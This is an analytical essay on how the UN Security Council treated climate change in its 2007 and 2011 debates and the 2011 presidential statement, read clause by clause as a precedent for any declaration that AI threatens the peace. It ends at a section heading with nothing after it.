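# Climate change in the UN Security Council as a precedent for declaring AI a threat to the peace

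## How the Security Council finds a threat to the peace

The United Nations Security Council has 15 member states, and the UN's members have given it the main responsibility for international peace and security. Since 2007, some governments have tried to get the Council to treat climate change as part of that responsibility. They have secured debates, one cautious statement by the Council's president, and clauses in resolutions on particular conflicts. Russia vetoed their general resolution in December 2021, and the Council has never declared climate change a "threat to the peace", the finding that allows it to impose sanctions or use force. As of November 2026, it had not made that finding about artificial intelligence either, and a proposal to do so would be subject to the same rules and the same five vetoes.

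### Who votes, and on what

The rules come from the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations. Article 23 gives China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States permanent seats on the Council. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. In Article 24, the UN's members give the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. The Council's responsibility is not exclusive, so the Assembly may also discuss peace and security, and other UN bodies deal with health, development and human rights. Much of the opposition to the Council taking up climate change has rested on the complaint that its 15 members are encroaching on a subject that belongs to bodies with wider membership.

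Under Article 27, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any members of the Council. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any permanent member can veto it by voting no. Read literally, "concurring" would require all five permanent members to vote yes, but the Council does not count an abstention as a veto. For example, Resolution 2812 (2026), on the Red Sea, passed with 13 votes while China and Russia abstained (UN Photo, *Security Council Meets on Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, 2026).

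The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) counts a permanent member's negative vote as a veto only if the draft otherwise had enough votes to pass. One draft described in Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) got four votes in favour, two against (Latvia and the United States) and nine abstentions, so it would have failed however the United States voted.

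Putting a subject on the agenda is a procedural matter. So are invitations to speakers and motions to adjourn, according to a list that Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Is the process for recommending an SG a "procedural" or a "substantive" question?*, take from the UN's own digest of Council practice. If members disagree about whether a matter is procedural, a permanent member can in principle veto that decision as well, which diplomats call the double veto. Sievers and Daws find no case of it since 1948, though an episode in 1959 leaves its status unclear. The procedural status of agenda questions is settled enough that a permanent member cannot stop a meeting alone, because at least seven of the 15 members must vote no or abstain to block it.

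Permanent members often lose procedural votes. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 32 such votes at formal meetings. Of these, 19 were on adopting the agenda, which the paper calls the "chokepoint" for a member trying to block a meeting. In June 2026 China and Russia argued that the Council had finished with Iran's nuclear programme and had no grounds to meet on it. They lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The United States has lost such votes too. In January 1992 it opposed letting the Palestinian observer take part in a meeting and lost 10 to 1, according to Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on*.

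Myanmar is the clearest example of what happens when a subject already on the Council's agenda comes back as a draft resolution. In September 2006 the Council put the country on its agenda by 10 votes to 4 with 1 abstention, over the objections of China and Russia. In January 2007 the United States and the United Kingdom brought a draft that called on Myanmar's government to stop attacking civilians and begin a political dialogue. It received the minimum nine votes needed for adoption, but China and Russia vetoed it. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Myanmar* (2007), both denied that Myanmar threatened international or regional peace and said that other UN bodies were already dealing with the situation there. South Africa, which also voted no, wanted the matter left to the Human Rights Council. Three months later the same 15 states held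 the Council's first debate on climate change.

Myanmar fits a wider pattern. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* notes that procedural motions have often concerned issues that had been, or would be, the subject of vetoes. When a subject needs a vote to get onto the agenda, its sponsors can already tell where a veto is likely to come from.

### "Threat to the peace" and "likely to endanger"

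Article 39 opens Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers enforcement. Under it, the Council determines whether a situation amounts to a "threat to the peace", to the graver "breach of the peace" or to aggression, the gravest of the three, and then recommends or orders a response. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains that the Council must make this determination before it can adopt enforcement measures.

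Once the Council has determined that there is a threat to the peace, Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations, transport, post, radio and "other means of communication", and breaking off diplomatic relations. If the Council considers these inadequate, Article 42 lets it act with air, sea or land forces. A government facing enforcement also loses its standard defence that the matter is domestic. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

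Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, has a weaker formula. Article 33 concerns disputes whose continuance is "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security", and obliges the parties to seek a solution by negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means. Article 34 lets the Council investigate a dispute, or any situation that might lead to "international friction", to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. Under this chapter the Council can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot impose sanctions.

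Saying that a situation is likely to endanger peace if it continues is a forecast, whereas determining a threat asserts that the threat exists now, even if the harm is still to come. Members who accept the forecast may still resist the determination because it opens the way to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Drafters therefore choose between the phrases carefully. In 2014 the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa constituted a threat to international peace and security, but in 2020 it called Covid-19 only "likely to endanger" them.

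Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, but not on those under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto a determination that its own conduct threatens the peace.

### The steps from debate to binding measures

Between a first conversation and a sanctions regime there are several places where a subject can come to rest.

| Step | What it takes | What the sponsors get |
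|---|---|---|
| Informal meeting | One willing member | Discussion, often with outside experts |
| Formal debate | No objection, or nine votes; no veto applies | A public record under a Council agenda item |
| Presidential statement | The agreement of all 15 members | Wording the whole Council has accepted |
| Resolution without a determination | Nine votes and no veto | Requests, recommendations, tasks for UN missions |
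| Determination | Nine votes and no veto | A finding under Article 39 |
| Binding measures | Nine votes and no veto, on the basis of a determination | Duties for all UN members, or the use of force |

The most common informal format is the Arria-formula meeting, which a member convenes outside the Council's official sessions. The procedural rules cover only formal meetings, so nobody can call a vote to stop one. In March 2018, a proposal to hear the UN's human rights chief on Syria got eight votes, one short of the nine it needed. Sievers and Daws report that the briefing went ahead at once as an Arria-formula meeting.

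Subjects do move from informal Council meetings to formal ones. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) traces cybersecurity from a first Arria-formula meeting, which Spain and Senegal convened in late 2016, to open debates under Estonia in June 2021 and South Korea in June 2024. States outside the Council may also speak in an open debate. Council members spent about eight years on these first two steps.

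The table is ordered by weight, but a weightier action is not always harder to adopt. A presidential statement needs consensus, according to the United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*, so any of the ten elected members can block one. A resolution can pass with six abstentions, or with six votes against if none comes from a permanent member. A text that fails as a presidential statement might therefore pass as a resolution, provided any permanent members who object are willing to abstain.

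The steps are also not a legal ranking. *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, on Sievers and Daws's website The Procedure of the UN Security Council, argues that a decision's enforceability depends on its content, not on whether the Council issues it as a resolution, a statement or a letter. This is a good reason not to assume that a statement can never bind anyone. It matters less for climate change and AI, where the dispute has been over whether the Council should adopt any substantive wording at all. The Council usually takes the last two steps in a single resolution, but it may determine that a threat exists and then only make recommendations.

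### How free the Council is to decide

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. The best-known judicial discussion of the phrase is in an October 1995 appeal decision by the ICTY, the tribunal the Council set up in 1993 to try war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The tribunal was ruling on an argument by one of its defendants, Duško Tadić, that the Council had no power to create it.

The judges gave the Council broad discretion. They wrote that an act of aggression lends itself to legal determination, while a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept". They added that the discretion is "not a totally unfettered" one, since a treaty created the Council and it must at least stay within the Purposes and Principles listed at the start of the Charter. They also gave the Council broad discretion over measures, treating the list in Article 41 as a set of examples, which mattered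 to them because the list does not include a criminal court.

It is unclear how far this ruling applies to climate change or AI, because the judges expressly declined to go further into the limits of the Council's discretion. They did not need to, since the war in Yugoslavia had begun long before the Council acted and Tadić had stopped contesting that it was a threat to the peace. They also examined the Council's powers only because their own jurisdiction depended on the answer. The International Court of Justice has disclaimed any general power to review the Council's decisions. A determination about something far removed from armed conflict would therefore be open to legal argument, but it is hard to see who could strike it down, so the limit in practice is whether the Council votes for it. Security Council Report likewise calls such determinations "fundamentally political rather than strictly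 legal".

Still, the judges described the Council's enforcement powers as coercive towards "the culprit State or entity" and mandatory for every other member. Climate change fits that description badly because of three features, which AI may share in part. It is diffuse, meaning that its sources and effects are spread over many places and actors. It is agentless, meaning that no state or armed group intends the harm and could be ordered to stop. It is also future-oriented, meaning that its main harm is expected later and is known through forecasts.

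Nothing in the Charter's text makes any of these features a bar to finding a threat. Article 39 does not mention a culprit, and Article 1 lists the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace" among the UN's purposes. But a member that wants to object can still use them as arguments, even in a conventional crisis. On 31 January 2022 the Council met at the United States' request to discuss the Russian troops massing at Ukraine's border. Russia objected that the meeting rested on "speculations and unfounded accusations", and lost the procedural vote by 10 to 2 with 3 abstentions. It invaded the following month. The agenda item for that meeting was "Threats to international peace and security", but discussing a situation under that heading does not amount to determining that it is a threat.

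### What a precedent is worth in the Council

No rule obliges the Council to follow its earlier decisions or to treat like cases alike, but its practice still counts. In the Tadić decision, the judges held that Article 39 covers civil wars, although it does not mention them, because the Council had repeatedly treated them as threats to the peace and UN members had generally accepted this. The Council had done so in the Congo in the 1960s and later in Liberia and Somalia. A reading of the Charter becomes part of its meaning when the Council repeats it and members accept it, which takes more than one resolution or a debate.

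Diplomats also use precedent informally, in bargaining. They cite old wording because someone has already agreed to it, and resist new wording because others may cite it later. In August 2022 Russia opposed a video address by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, arguing that members had presented two earlier ones as exceptions that set no precedent, and that a third could hardly be an exception. Thirteen members voted to hear him anyway. The climate record is mostly this kind of precedent. It shows which words states have accepted, who objected and on what grounds, but it binds nobody. Nor does refusing to make a determination one year legally prevent the Council from making it the next.

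The oldest item in that record is a statement the Council's members agreed on 31 January 1992, 15 years before the climate debates. It was the Council's first meeting at the level of heads of state and government, and leaders of all five permanent members attended. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), document S/23500, records their declaration that non-military sources of instability in the "economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had "become threats to peace and security".

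Taken alone, that sentence would give advocates of climate action nearly everything they later asked for, with the consent of all five permanent members. But the next sentence removes most of that support by assigning the solution of these matters to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies". The leaders gave the Council itself a role only in the passage on weapons of mass destruction, a page later. It says the spread of such weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", and it commits the Council's members to working to prevent it and to taking "appropriate action". Neither passage is a determination, since the text is a presidential statement and does not invoke Article 39.

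## The first climate debate, April 2007

The Council first debated climate change on 17 April 2007. Britain held the rotating monthly presidency, and its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired the meeting. Nobody proposed a text or voted, so the debate produced only speeches and letters. Governments have continued to use many of the arguments in them.

### Britain's case

Twelve days earlier Emyr Jones Parry, Britain's ambassador to the UN, had sent round a concept paper, the background note that a presidency circulates before a debate of this kind. The paper, annexed to *Letter dated 5 April 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (Jones Parry, 2007), starts from a dilemma. Without economic growth, a rising world population faces more conflict. But growth needs energy, much of it from fossil fuels, and burning more of them without cutting emissions speeds up climate change, which brings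 its own security risks.

Jones Parry then described six ways climate change could lead to conflict. Rising seas and melting ice could move coastlines, submerge island states and open new shipping lanes, causing disputes over maritime zones. People would leave places that had lost their land, water or harvests, and could upset the ethnic balance where they settled. Some estimates put their number at up to 200 million by mid-century. Communities and states would compete for scarcer farmland, fish and fresh water, and the supply of fresh water might fall by at least 20 to 30 per cent in some regions. Countries would change their energy sources, either to cut emissions or because melting glaciers had altered the rivers that drove their hydroelectric plants. Damage to development would widen inequality, and extreme weather would bring humanitarian crises that some governments could not handle.

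Jones Parry qualified most of these routes. Migration "does not in itself lead directly to conflict". Gradual changes in energy supply probably would not cause fighting, though sudden ones might. Tensions over development were dangerous mainly in weak states with severe inequality between groups. The boldest empirical claim was a "proven correlation" between drought and high-intensity conflict in some regions. The paper cites no study for it, and even a proven correlation would not show that drought had caused the fighting.

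In the paper's account, the immediate causes of war would remain power struggles, ideology, ethnic and religious tension, and inequality, and climate change could make them worse. Beckett told the Council that climate change was a "threat multiplier", a phrase that a group of retired American admirals and generals had used in a report published the day before. The claim that warming can worsen conflicts is easier to defend than the claim that it starts wars by itself, but it gives the Council little to act on under Article 39. If drought aggravates a civil war, the Council can already deal with the war, and it is hard to say what a separate finding about the drought would add.

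Britain did not ask the Council to determine that climate change was a threat to the peace. Its paper describes the six subjects it covers as "closely associated with threats to international peace and security", which stops short of calling climate change itself a threat. It closes with five questions for members: which risks mattered most, where knowledge was thin, how the Council could give climate more weight in preventing conflict, how to support states at risk, and what UN staff should report.

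Some ministers were less careful with the evidence than Jones Parry. Vittorio Craxi of Italy said that environmental degradation related to climate change might drive whole populations from their homes, an estimated 50 million people by 2010. Bert Koenders of the Netherlands also gave a figure of 50 million by 2010, but for "environmental refugees", not yet counting any effect of climate change. Both speeches appear in the United Nations' detailed summary of the meeting, *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007). A case that depends on forecasts is vulnerable to this kind of inconsistency. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, asked governments to avoid panic and rely on sound science.

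### Why Britain sought no outcome

The Council's members had agreed on 3 April to hold the debate, and Jones Parry promised in his covering letter that it would have "no formal outcome". That concession seems to have been a large part of what made the meeting possible. According to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 2* (2007), Russia and China had doubted whether the Council could usefully address climate change within its mandate. Britain eased those doubts by limiting the paper to security effects, recognising the primacy of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the 1992 treaty under which states negotiate emission cuts), and proposing no action. Britain could have risked a procedural vote, where no veto applies, but it did not need one.

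According to the news agency IPS, Jones Parry told reporters beforehand that holding a meeting was important in itself. Others did not want it to lead to anything further. Dumisani Kumalo of South Africa attached "great importance" to the British assurance that there would be no outcome or summary, and he hoped the discussion would not put climate on the Council's agenda. In a narrow sense it did not, since the official record published by the United Nations (2007) gives the agenda item as "Letter dated 5 April 2007 from the Permanent Representative of the United Kingdom", which does not mention climate.

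There was a model for starting this way. In January 2000 the United States brought HIV/AIDS in Africa to the Council, when most governments still saw it as a matter of public health. That debate had no immediate outcome either, but that July the Council adopted a resolution on the disease and peacekeeping troops. Security Council Report drew the parallel before the climate debate, and Koenders recalled the HIV/AIDS discussions during it. The comparison makes the British plan look somewhat stronger than it was, because the Council could address HIV/AIDS through the peacekeeping missions it runs and had no obvious equivalent for greenhouse gases.

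### How many spoke

Counts of the speakers vary. The headline of the UN's summary gives "over 50". Jones Parry (2007), reviewing the British presidency a month later in *Letter dated 14 May 2007 from the Permanent Representative*, counted all the Council's members and "more than 40" other states. According to an article giving the British view in the *UN Chronicle* (2007), a UN magazine, 55 countries signed up, a record for a thematic debate.

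The summary names participants from 55 states, 15 on the Council and 40 outside it. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon also took part, and Beckett spoke both as president and for Britain. Five of the states also spoke for groups: Germany for the European Union, Pakistan for the Group of 77 and China, Cuba for the Non-Aligned Movement, Sudan for the African Group and Papua New Guinea for the Pacific Islands Forum. The number of speeches therefore understates how many governments had a stake in what was said, and some of those governments belonged to groups that disagreed with each other.

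### The objections and the replies

The most formal protest came before the meeting opened. On 12 April the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 117 states founded by countries outside the Cold War blocs, wrote to the Council to complain that it continued to encroach on other UN bodies. The Group of 77, a bloc of about 130 developing countries, made the fuller argument four days later in the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 April 2007 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* (2007). The group's chairman, Munir Akram, wrote that the Charter makes the Council responsible for peace and security, and the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council responsible for economic and social development, which he said includes energy and climate change. He added that states had already negotiated a climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrial countries,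 and that "no role was envisaged for the Security Council" in either. He argued that the Council "compromises the rights of the general membership" each time it takes over such a subject.

Members of the Group of 77 had already raised similar concerns in 2006, when the Council discussed procurement for peacekeeping. But developing countries were less united than the letters suggest. Security Council Report noted that the Non-Aligned Movement had itself placed climate change among peace and security issues in a letter of September 2006, and that the movement's members on the Council seemed ready to support the debate. Congo's representative, Basile Ikouebe, shared the Group of 77's concerns about the division of labour but still wanted the Council to "sound an alarm bell" and leave the details to other bodies.

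Beckett answered that the Council was not trying to pre-empt anyone, and that Britain would welcome similar debates in the Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. Robert Aisi of Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said they did not expect the Council to join the negotiations under the climate convention. They wanted it to keep the subject under continuous review, and to consider what happens to a state's sovereignty and legal rights when it loses its land. Those questions concern the existence of states and are hard to treat as development issues. But the replies dealt only with what the Council would do that day. They could not settle what sponsors might ask for at the next meeting, and Akram's letter had ended with the hope that the debate would not "create a precedent".

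China's ambassador, Liu Zhenmin, said the Council had no "professional competence in handling climate change" and would struggle to help poor countries find better ways of adapting. Peter Maurer of Switzerland treated this as a problem the Council could fix, either by hearing experts from the UN Environment Programme when it discussed a particular conflict or by creating a post of environmental adviser. Beckett made the narrower argument that the Council could help build a shared understanding of what climate change would mean for security. Neither claimed that the Council could design sea walls or set emission targets, so they left China's point largely unanswered on adaptation and mitigation.

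Nassir Abdulaziz Al-Nasser of Qatar, then an elected member of the Council, said that the balance of power among its 15 members made it the wrong instrument. He did not oppose binding action as such, and called for mechanisms with wider representation that were "capable of enforcing their resolutions". Beckett pointed to the number of delegations from outside the Council that had chosen to speak, and Aisi called the Council "the paramount international forum available to us". The 40 visiting states could speak in the open debate but could not vote, and no small island state had a seat on the Council.

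The argument about responsibility went deeper, because it concerned who would pay. Under the climate convention, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all must act but rich countries must do more because they have emitted most. The Charter has no such rule. Security discussions also tend to focus on places where violence is likely, and the British paper named the Sahel, the Horn of Africa and parts of the Middle East, Asia and the Pacific, and also cited weak governance. Developing countries had reason to fear that they would be treated as the problem to be managed while the largest emitters drew less attention. Kumalo applied the security argument to the big emitters of the developed world, saying that their failure to shoulder their responsibilities could itself contribute to instability.

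Alejandro Wolff, speaking for the United States, said that the most effective way to strengthen security was to help states govern themselves well, which leaves much of the remedy to the countries that suffer the damage. He cited a US target of cutting the greenhouse gas intensity of the country's economy by 18 per cent between 2002 and 2012. Intensity is emissions per unit of output, so a growing economy can meet such a target while its total emissions rise.

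Beckett replied that countries could build a low-carbon economy without sacrificing development. Germany's minister, Heidemarie Wieczorek-Zeul, pointed to the European Union's decision to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 whatever others did. Aisi said the Pacific islands wanted the Council to ensure that every country contributed in line with its resources and capacities. This comes close to asking the Council to enforce the principle that the Group of 77 feared it would sideline.

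### Emissions as an attack

Two speakers described greenhouse gas emissions themselves as a form of violence. Kaire Mbuende of Namibia compared their effect on developing countries to "low-intensity biological or chemical warfare". Afelee Pita of Tuvalu, a Pacific state of low-lying atolls, spoke of a "warming war" fought with chimney stacks and exhaust pipes.

In his best-known line, Aisi said that climate change was no less threatening to small islands than guns and bombs were to large nations. He compared the size of the harm without accusing anybody. Ikouebe came nearer to an accusation when he said that the poor would pay for the excess consumption and carefree attitude of the rich.

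These speeches make it harder to call climate change a risk without an agent. People produce the emissions, and governments can be required to limit them, as industrial countries already were under the Kyoto Protocol. But nobody burned coal in order to drown Tuvalu, so the language of warfare implies a hostile intent that was absent. The source is also diffuse, since the exhaust pipes Pita called weapons belong to hundreds of millions of drivers. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed a determination aimed at the main emitters, and all five were industrial powers with large emissions of their own.

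Ghana's representative, L.K. Christian, cited credible reports that nomadic Fulani herders, pushed into farming areas as the Sahara expanded, were arming themselves with assault rifles to confront the farmers there. He wanted the Council to evaluate the dangers of such confrontations from time to time. In his example, the immediate threat came from armed men, whom the Council has long experience of dealing with. It could respond to them without deciding anything about emissions.

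### What the debate changed

The Council adopted no text, so the *UN Chronicle* article went too far in calling the debate a landmark that "marked the recognition of climate change as a core security issue". Jones Parry was more careful in his own review, writing that many states had acknowledged the security implications while others thought the Council an inappropriate place to discuss them. The permanent members were also divided. Britain and France argued that the subject fell within the Council's work on preventing conflict. China thought it belonged elsewhere, and Churkin said the Council should deal only with matters directly under its mandate, an objection Russia later raised about artificial intelligence. Wolff discussed American policy and good government but did not address the Council's role.

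Britain got a public record in the Council's name and set up a "Friends" group of sympathetic states to keep pursuing the subject. Security Council Report had suggested that the Council follow up by putting climate into resolutions on particular countries or by asking the Secretary-General to report on it, but the debate committed the Council to neither. The Pacific islands had asked for continuous review, while Liu had asked members to treat the debate as an exception, with no outcome documents or follow-up. The Council's practice over the next four years was closer to Liu's request, and it did not hold a second debate on climate change until 2011.

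## The 2011 debate and the presidential statement

After 2007 the Pacific island states took climate change to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Their draft of early 2009 still called on the Security Council to consider and address the threat climate change posed to security, according to IISD (2009), a Canadian research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

The UN General Assembly adopted a softer text without a vote on 3 June 2009. Resolution 63/281, *Climate change and its possible security implications* (2009), invited "the relevant organs of the United Nations" to intensify their work on the subject within their respective mandates. Supporters of a Council role could count the Council among these organs, and opponents could leave it out. The preamble also accommodated both sides by recognising the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security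 while placing climate change among the sustainable development issues that belong to the Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, later said that his government had joined the consensus as a compromise.

Marlene Moses of Nauru, speaking for the Pacific islands, said climate change had "very real implications for international peace and security". Dialogue Earth's *Islands win symbolic climate victory* called General Assembly resolutions largely symbolic, though several UN representatives valued the resolution on climate change as the first to link it explicitly to security.

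### The idea of a threat multiplier

The Assembly also asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to report on the possible security implications of climate change. His report, A/64/350, came out later in 2009 and built on the term "threat multiplier", which Margaret Beckett had used in the first debate. Sylvie Lucas of Luxembourg summarised the report at the UN Security Council's *6587th meeting* (2011). According to her summary, climate change worsens existing dangers, such as persistent poverty, communities with a history of mistrust, and weak institutions for managing resources and settling conflicts.

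A threat multiplier worsens problems that already exist. A drought is most dangerous where herders and farmers already distrust each other and no court or council of elders can settle a dispute over a well. In a country without those problems, the same drought reduces harvests and incomes but probably does not lead to violence.

Some effects do not fit the idea that climate change aggravates existing conflicts. An atoll, for example, can disappear under the sea where there was no earlier dispute. Lucas listed such effects separately as new threats, including competition for shared resources such as water, and the loss of territory, which could displace people and leave them stateless.

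Governments used the term "threat multiplier" loosely. Slovenia's representative called climate change "a threat multiplier, a root cause or an underlying cause" of instability in a single sentence, though these are different claims. Showing that drought was the root cause of a war requires ruling out the other explanations, while showing that it aggravated the war only requires showing that the fighting would otherwise have been milder, which is still difficult.

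The evidence was a weak point of the report. The Assembly had asked for a report based on the views of governments and international organisations, though Ban also drew on scientific work. In 2011 Churkin complained that it contained no "serious arguments" for putting climate change on the Council's agenda. He said that it dealt in hypotheticals, that data to establish correlations were lacking, and that it never mentioned the Security Council.

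### The debate of 20 July 2011

Germany held the Council's presidency in July 2011 and, unlike Britain in 2007, wanted the members to agree on a text. This was harder than holding a debate, because a presidential statement needs the consent of all 15 members. Security Council Report's *July 2011 Monthly Forecast* (2011) listed the members' options. They could recognise that climate change and security were connected, or note that peacekeeping should take climate into account where it mattered. They could ask the Secretary-General for a dedicated report and a way of evaluating climate change as a trigger of conflict, or they could take no action.

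Diplomats began negotiating a draft statement on 8 July, according to Security Council Report's *Impact of Climate Change Debate* (2011). On 19 July, the day before the debate, they were about to discuss a third version. Security Council Report's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2011) noted that the members who preferred no statement had not changed their positions.

The meeting opened the next morning without an agreement. About 65 speakers took part, somewhat more than in 2007, and this time the agenda explicitly named the "impact of climate change". Germany's background note concentrated on rising seas and food. In it, Germany argued that some islands already needed to evacuate residents, and named seven countries on the Council's agenda, among them Afghanistan, Somalia and Sudan, where nearly half or more of the labour force worked in agriculture and a major drought could undo efforts to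 build peace. The note and most of the speeches below appear in the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says ‘Contextual Information’ on Possible Security Implications* (2011).

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on the Impact of Climate Change*, Ban recalled the 2007 argument over whether the Council should discuss the subject at all, and said that doing so was essential. He then claimed more than his own report's central idea supports, saying that climate change not only exacerbates threats to peace but "is a threat to international peace and security". The Council normally uses that phrase when it makes a determination under Article 39. The Charter allows a Secretary-General to bring to the Council any matter that he thinks may threaten peace, but only the Council can make the determination.

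Achim Steiner, head of the UN Environment Programme, kept to the label "threat multiplier". He thought the choice between the two labels mattered less and less, and that the real question was how to manage the risks. That is sensible for an environmental agency, but the Council's enforcement powers depend on which label it accepts. Steiner said that regional shifts in climate were intensifying competition for scarce water and land, and that this competition already played a major part in local fighting in Darfur, Chad, northern Kenya and the Central African Republic. He added that ten peacekeeping operations, costing $35 billion, had gone to countries where natural resources had played a key role in conflict. This was half of all the money ever spent on peacekeeping. However, natural resources include diamonds and oil, so the figure is weak evidence about climate.

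Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, spoke for the Pacific islands, the Maldives, Seychelles and Timor-Leste. The Pacific states had asked the Council in 2007 to keep climate change under review. Stephen now asked it to formally recognise climate change as a threat to international peace and security, as great as nuclear proliferation or terrorism. He also wanted a special representative on climate and security, and an assessment of whether the UN could respond to the security effects, but he did not ask for sanctions or any other enforcement measure. Still, the recognition he sought was in substance an Article 39 finding, and members who worried about what it might lead to had reason to refuse it.

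Susan Rice, the American ambassador, spoke while agreement still seemed out of reach. She said the Council had been unable to agree even that climate change had the potential to affect international peace and security. Dozens of countries whose existence was at stake had asked for recognition, she said, and because a few members refused, the Council was telling them "tough luck". She added, "This is more than disappointing. It's pathetic." Her predecessor had not addressed the Council's role in the 2007 debate, so the American position had changed considerably in four years. Gérard Araud of France also regretted that the Council was not ready to speak collectively, while Britain's ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, still hoped for a statement.

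Churkin did not deny that the islands were in danger, and he called for urgent aid to help countries adapt. He objected to the Council's involvement, which he said would add nothing and would make the subject more political. Wang Min of China accepted that climate change could affect security but called it "fundamentally" a matter of sustainable development, which the Council had no means or resources to address. Hardeep Singh Puri of India made a similar point about the Council's means. Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti of Brazil argued that environmental effects did not threaten international peace on their own. A government could accept that climate change is a threat multiplier and still agree with her, so accepting that idea commits it to little.

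Egypt, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, and Argentina, speaking for the Group of 77, repeated the warning that the Council should not encroach on other bodies. The Group of 77 (2011) published its chairman's view the same day: "Nothing can be gained from such a narrow approach".

Several of the groups' members were less opposed. Nawaf Salam of Lebanon aligned himself with both groups but told the Council that the discussion was not an encroachment. Pakistan, whose ambassador had signed the Group of 77's protest in 2007, now called the debate an important contribution to a solution under the climate convention and said the islands' fears were legitimate. Costa Rica associated itself with the Group of 77 but saw a role for the Council in preventing struggles over water and forced displacement. Its representative also told the five permanent members, "all major emitters" with a veto, that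 cutting their own emissions would be their best contribution to peace.

Council members agreed on the presidential statement towards the end of the debate, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update* (2011). The journalist Raghavan (2011) reported in *SC voices concern over long-term adverse effects of climate change* that Russia had rejected the first text and accepted a weaker one after talks with Germany. Peter Wittig, the German ambassador, read out the agreed statement. Near the end of the speakers' list, Spain's representative welcomed that the members had "finally" reached agreement.

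### The text, clause by clause

The statement, S/PRST/2011/15, has eight paragraphs, and the Council expresses no concern about climate change until the sixth. In the first, it reaffirms its primary responsibility for peace and security and stresses conflict prevention, which Britain and France had always used to justify the debates.

Paragraphs two to five defer to other bodies. The Council recognises that responsibility for sustainable development issues, "including climate change", lies with the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. This wording comes almost unchanged from the preamble of Resolution 63/281, and it accepts the Group of 77's 2007 position that climate change is a sustainable development issue. The Council then underlines the resolution itself, including the passages that call the climate convention "the key instrument" and recall the principle of common but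 differentiated responsibilities. Developing countries had feared that a security debate would push that principle aside, but the Council's statement included it. The same paragraph repeats the invitation to "relevant organs", so the sponsors kept a basis for Council involvement. Finally, the Council notes Ban's report and a later Assembly resolution on protecting the climate. In UN usage, "noting" a document implies neither approval nor rejection.

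In the sixth paragraph, the Council expresses concern about "possible adverse effects of climate change", which it says "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats" to peace and security. The qualifiers "possible", "may", "in the long run" and "certain existing" each weaken the claim.

The Council's statement referred to "possible" adverse effects, which made the harm itself uncertain. Two years earlier, the General Assembly had been "deeply concerned" that "the adverse impacts of climate change" could have possible security implications. It accepted that there would be impacts and treated only their implications for security as uncertain. The Council also dropped the word "deeply". That same morning, Steiner had reminded members that climate scientists called the warming "unequivocal".

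The word "may" then adds doubt about the link between those effects and conflict. It is weaker than "likely", the word used in Chapter VI of the Charter. The Council therefore did not say that those effects were likely to endanger peace, much less determine that they were a threat to the peace.

The phrase "in the long run" puts the danger in the future, although Rice had said many of the effects were already present and the UN had declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia that day. A government that thinks the Council should deal with current crises can cite the phrase as agreed language.

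"Aggravate" expresses the idea of a threat multiplier without using the term. The wording covers climate change making a threat worse, but not creating one. "Existing" reinforces this limit, because the threat must already be there. Germany had gone further in its note, arguing that food insecurity could itself "create a threat" to peace. "Certain" leaves the threats unnamed, so no government had to accept that a conflict in its own territory or neighbourhood was among them.

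This sentence did not fit the islands, since Nauru, for example, had no existing conflict for rising seas to aggravate. The seventh paragraph covers them. In it, the Council expresses concern that security implications may arise when states lose territory to rising seas, "in particular in small low-lying island States". This is the boldest part of the statement in that it requires no existing threat and omits "in the long run". But the Council still hedged twice, writing that "possible" implications "may arise", and it referred to "security implications" where Stephen had asked for "a threat to international peace and security". It also did not say what would follow for a state that had lost its land, though the Pacific islands had raised the question in 2007.

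Only the last paragraph of the statement assigns a task. The Council asks the Secretary-General to include "contextual information" in his reports on, among other things, the possible security implications of climate change. The request covers only matters already before the Council, and only cases where such issues drive conflict, hinder the Council's mandates or endanger the consolidation of peace. The Council set no deadline, created no post and requested neither a dedicated report nor the regular reports on climate and security that Denmark had offered that afternoon to support.

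Germany had a precedent for this language in a statement from earlier that year, S/PRST/2011/4, which its note quoted. In it, the Council had made the same request about social and economic issues. Members who had accepted the wording then could hardly call it dangerous when it was applied to climate. The request was the part of the climate text most likely to have a practical effect, because the Secretary-General regularly reports to the Council on the conflicts on its agenda.

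### Why the statement is not a determination

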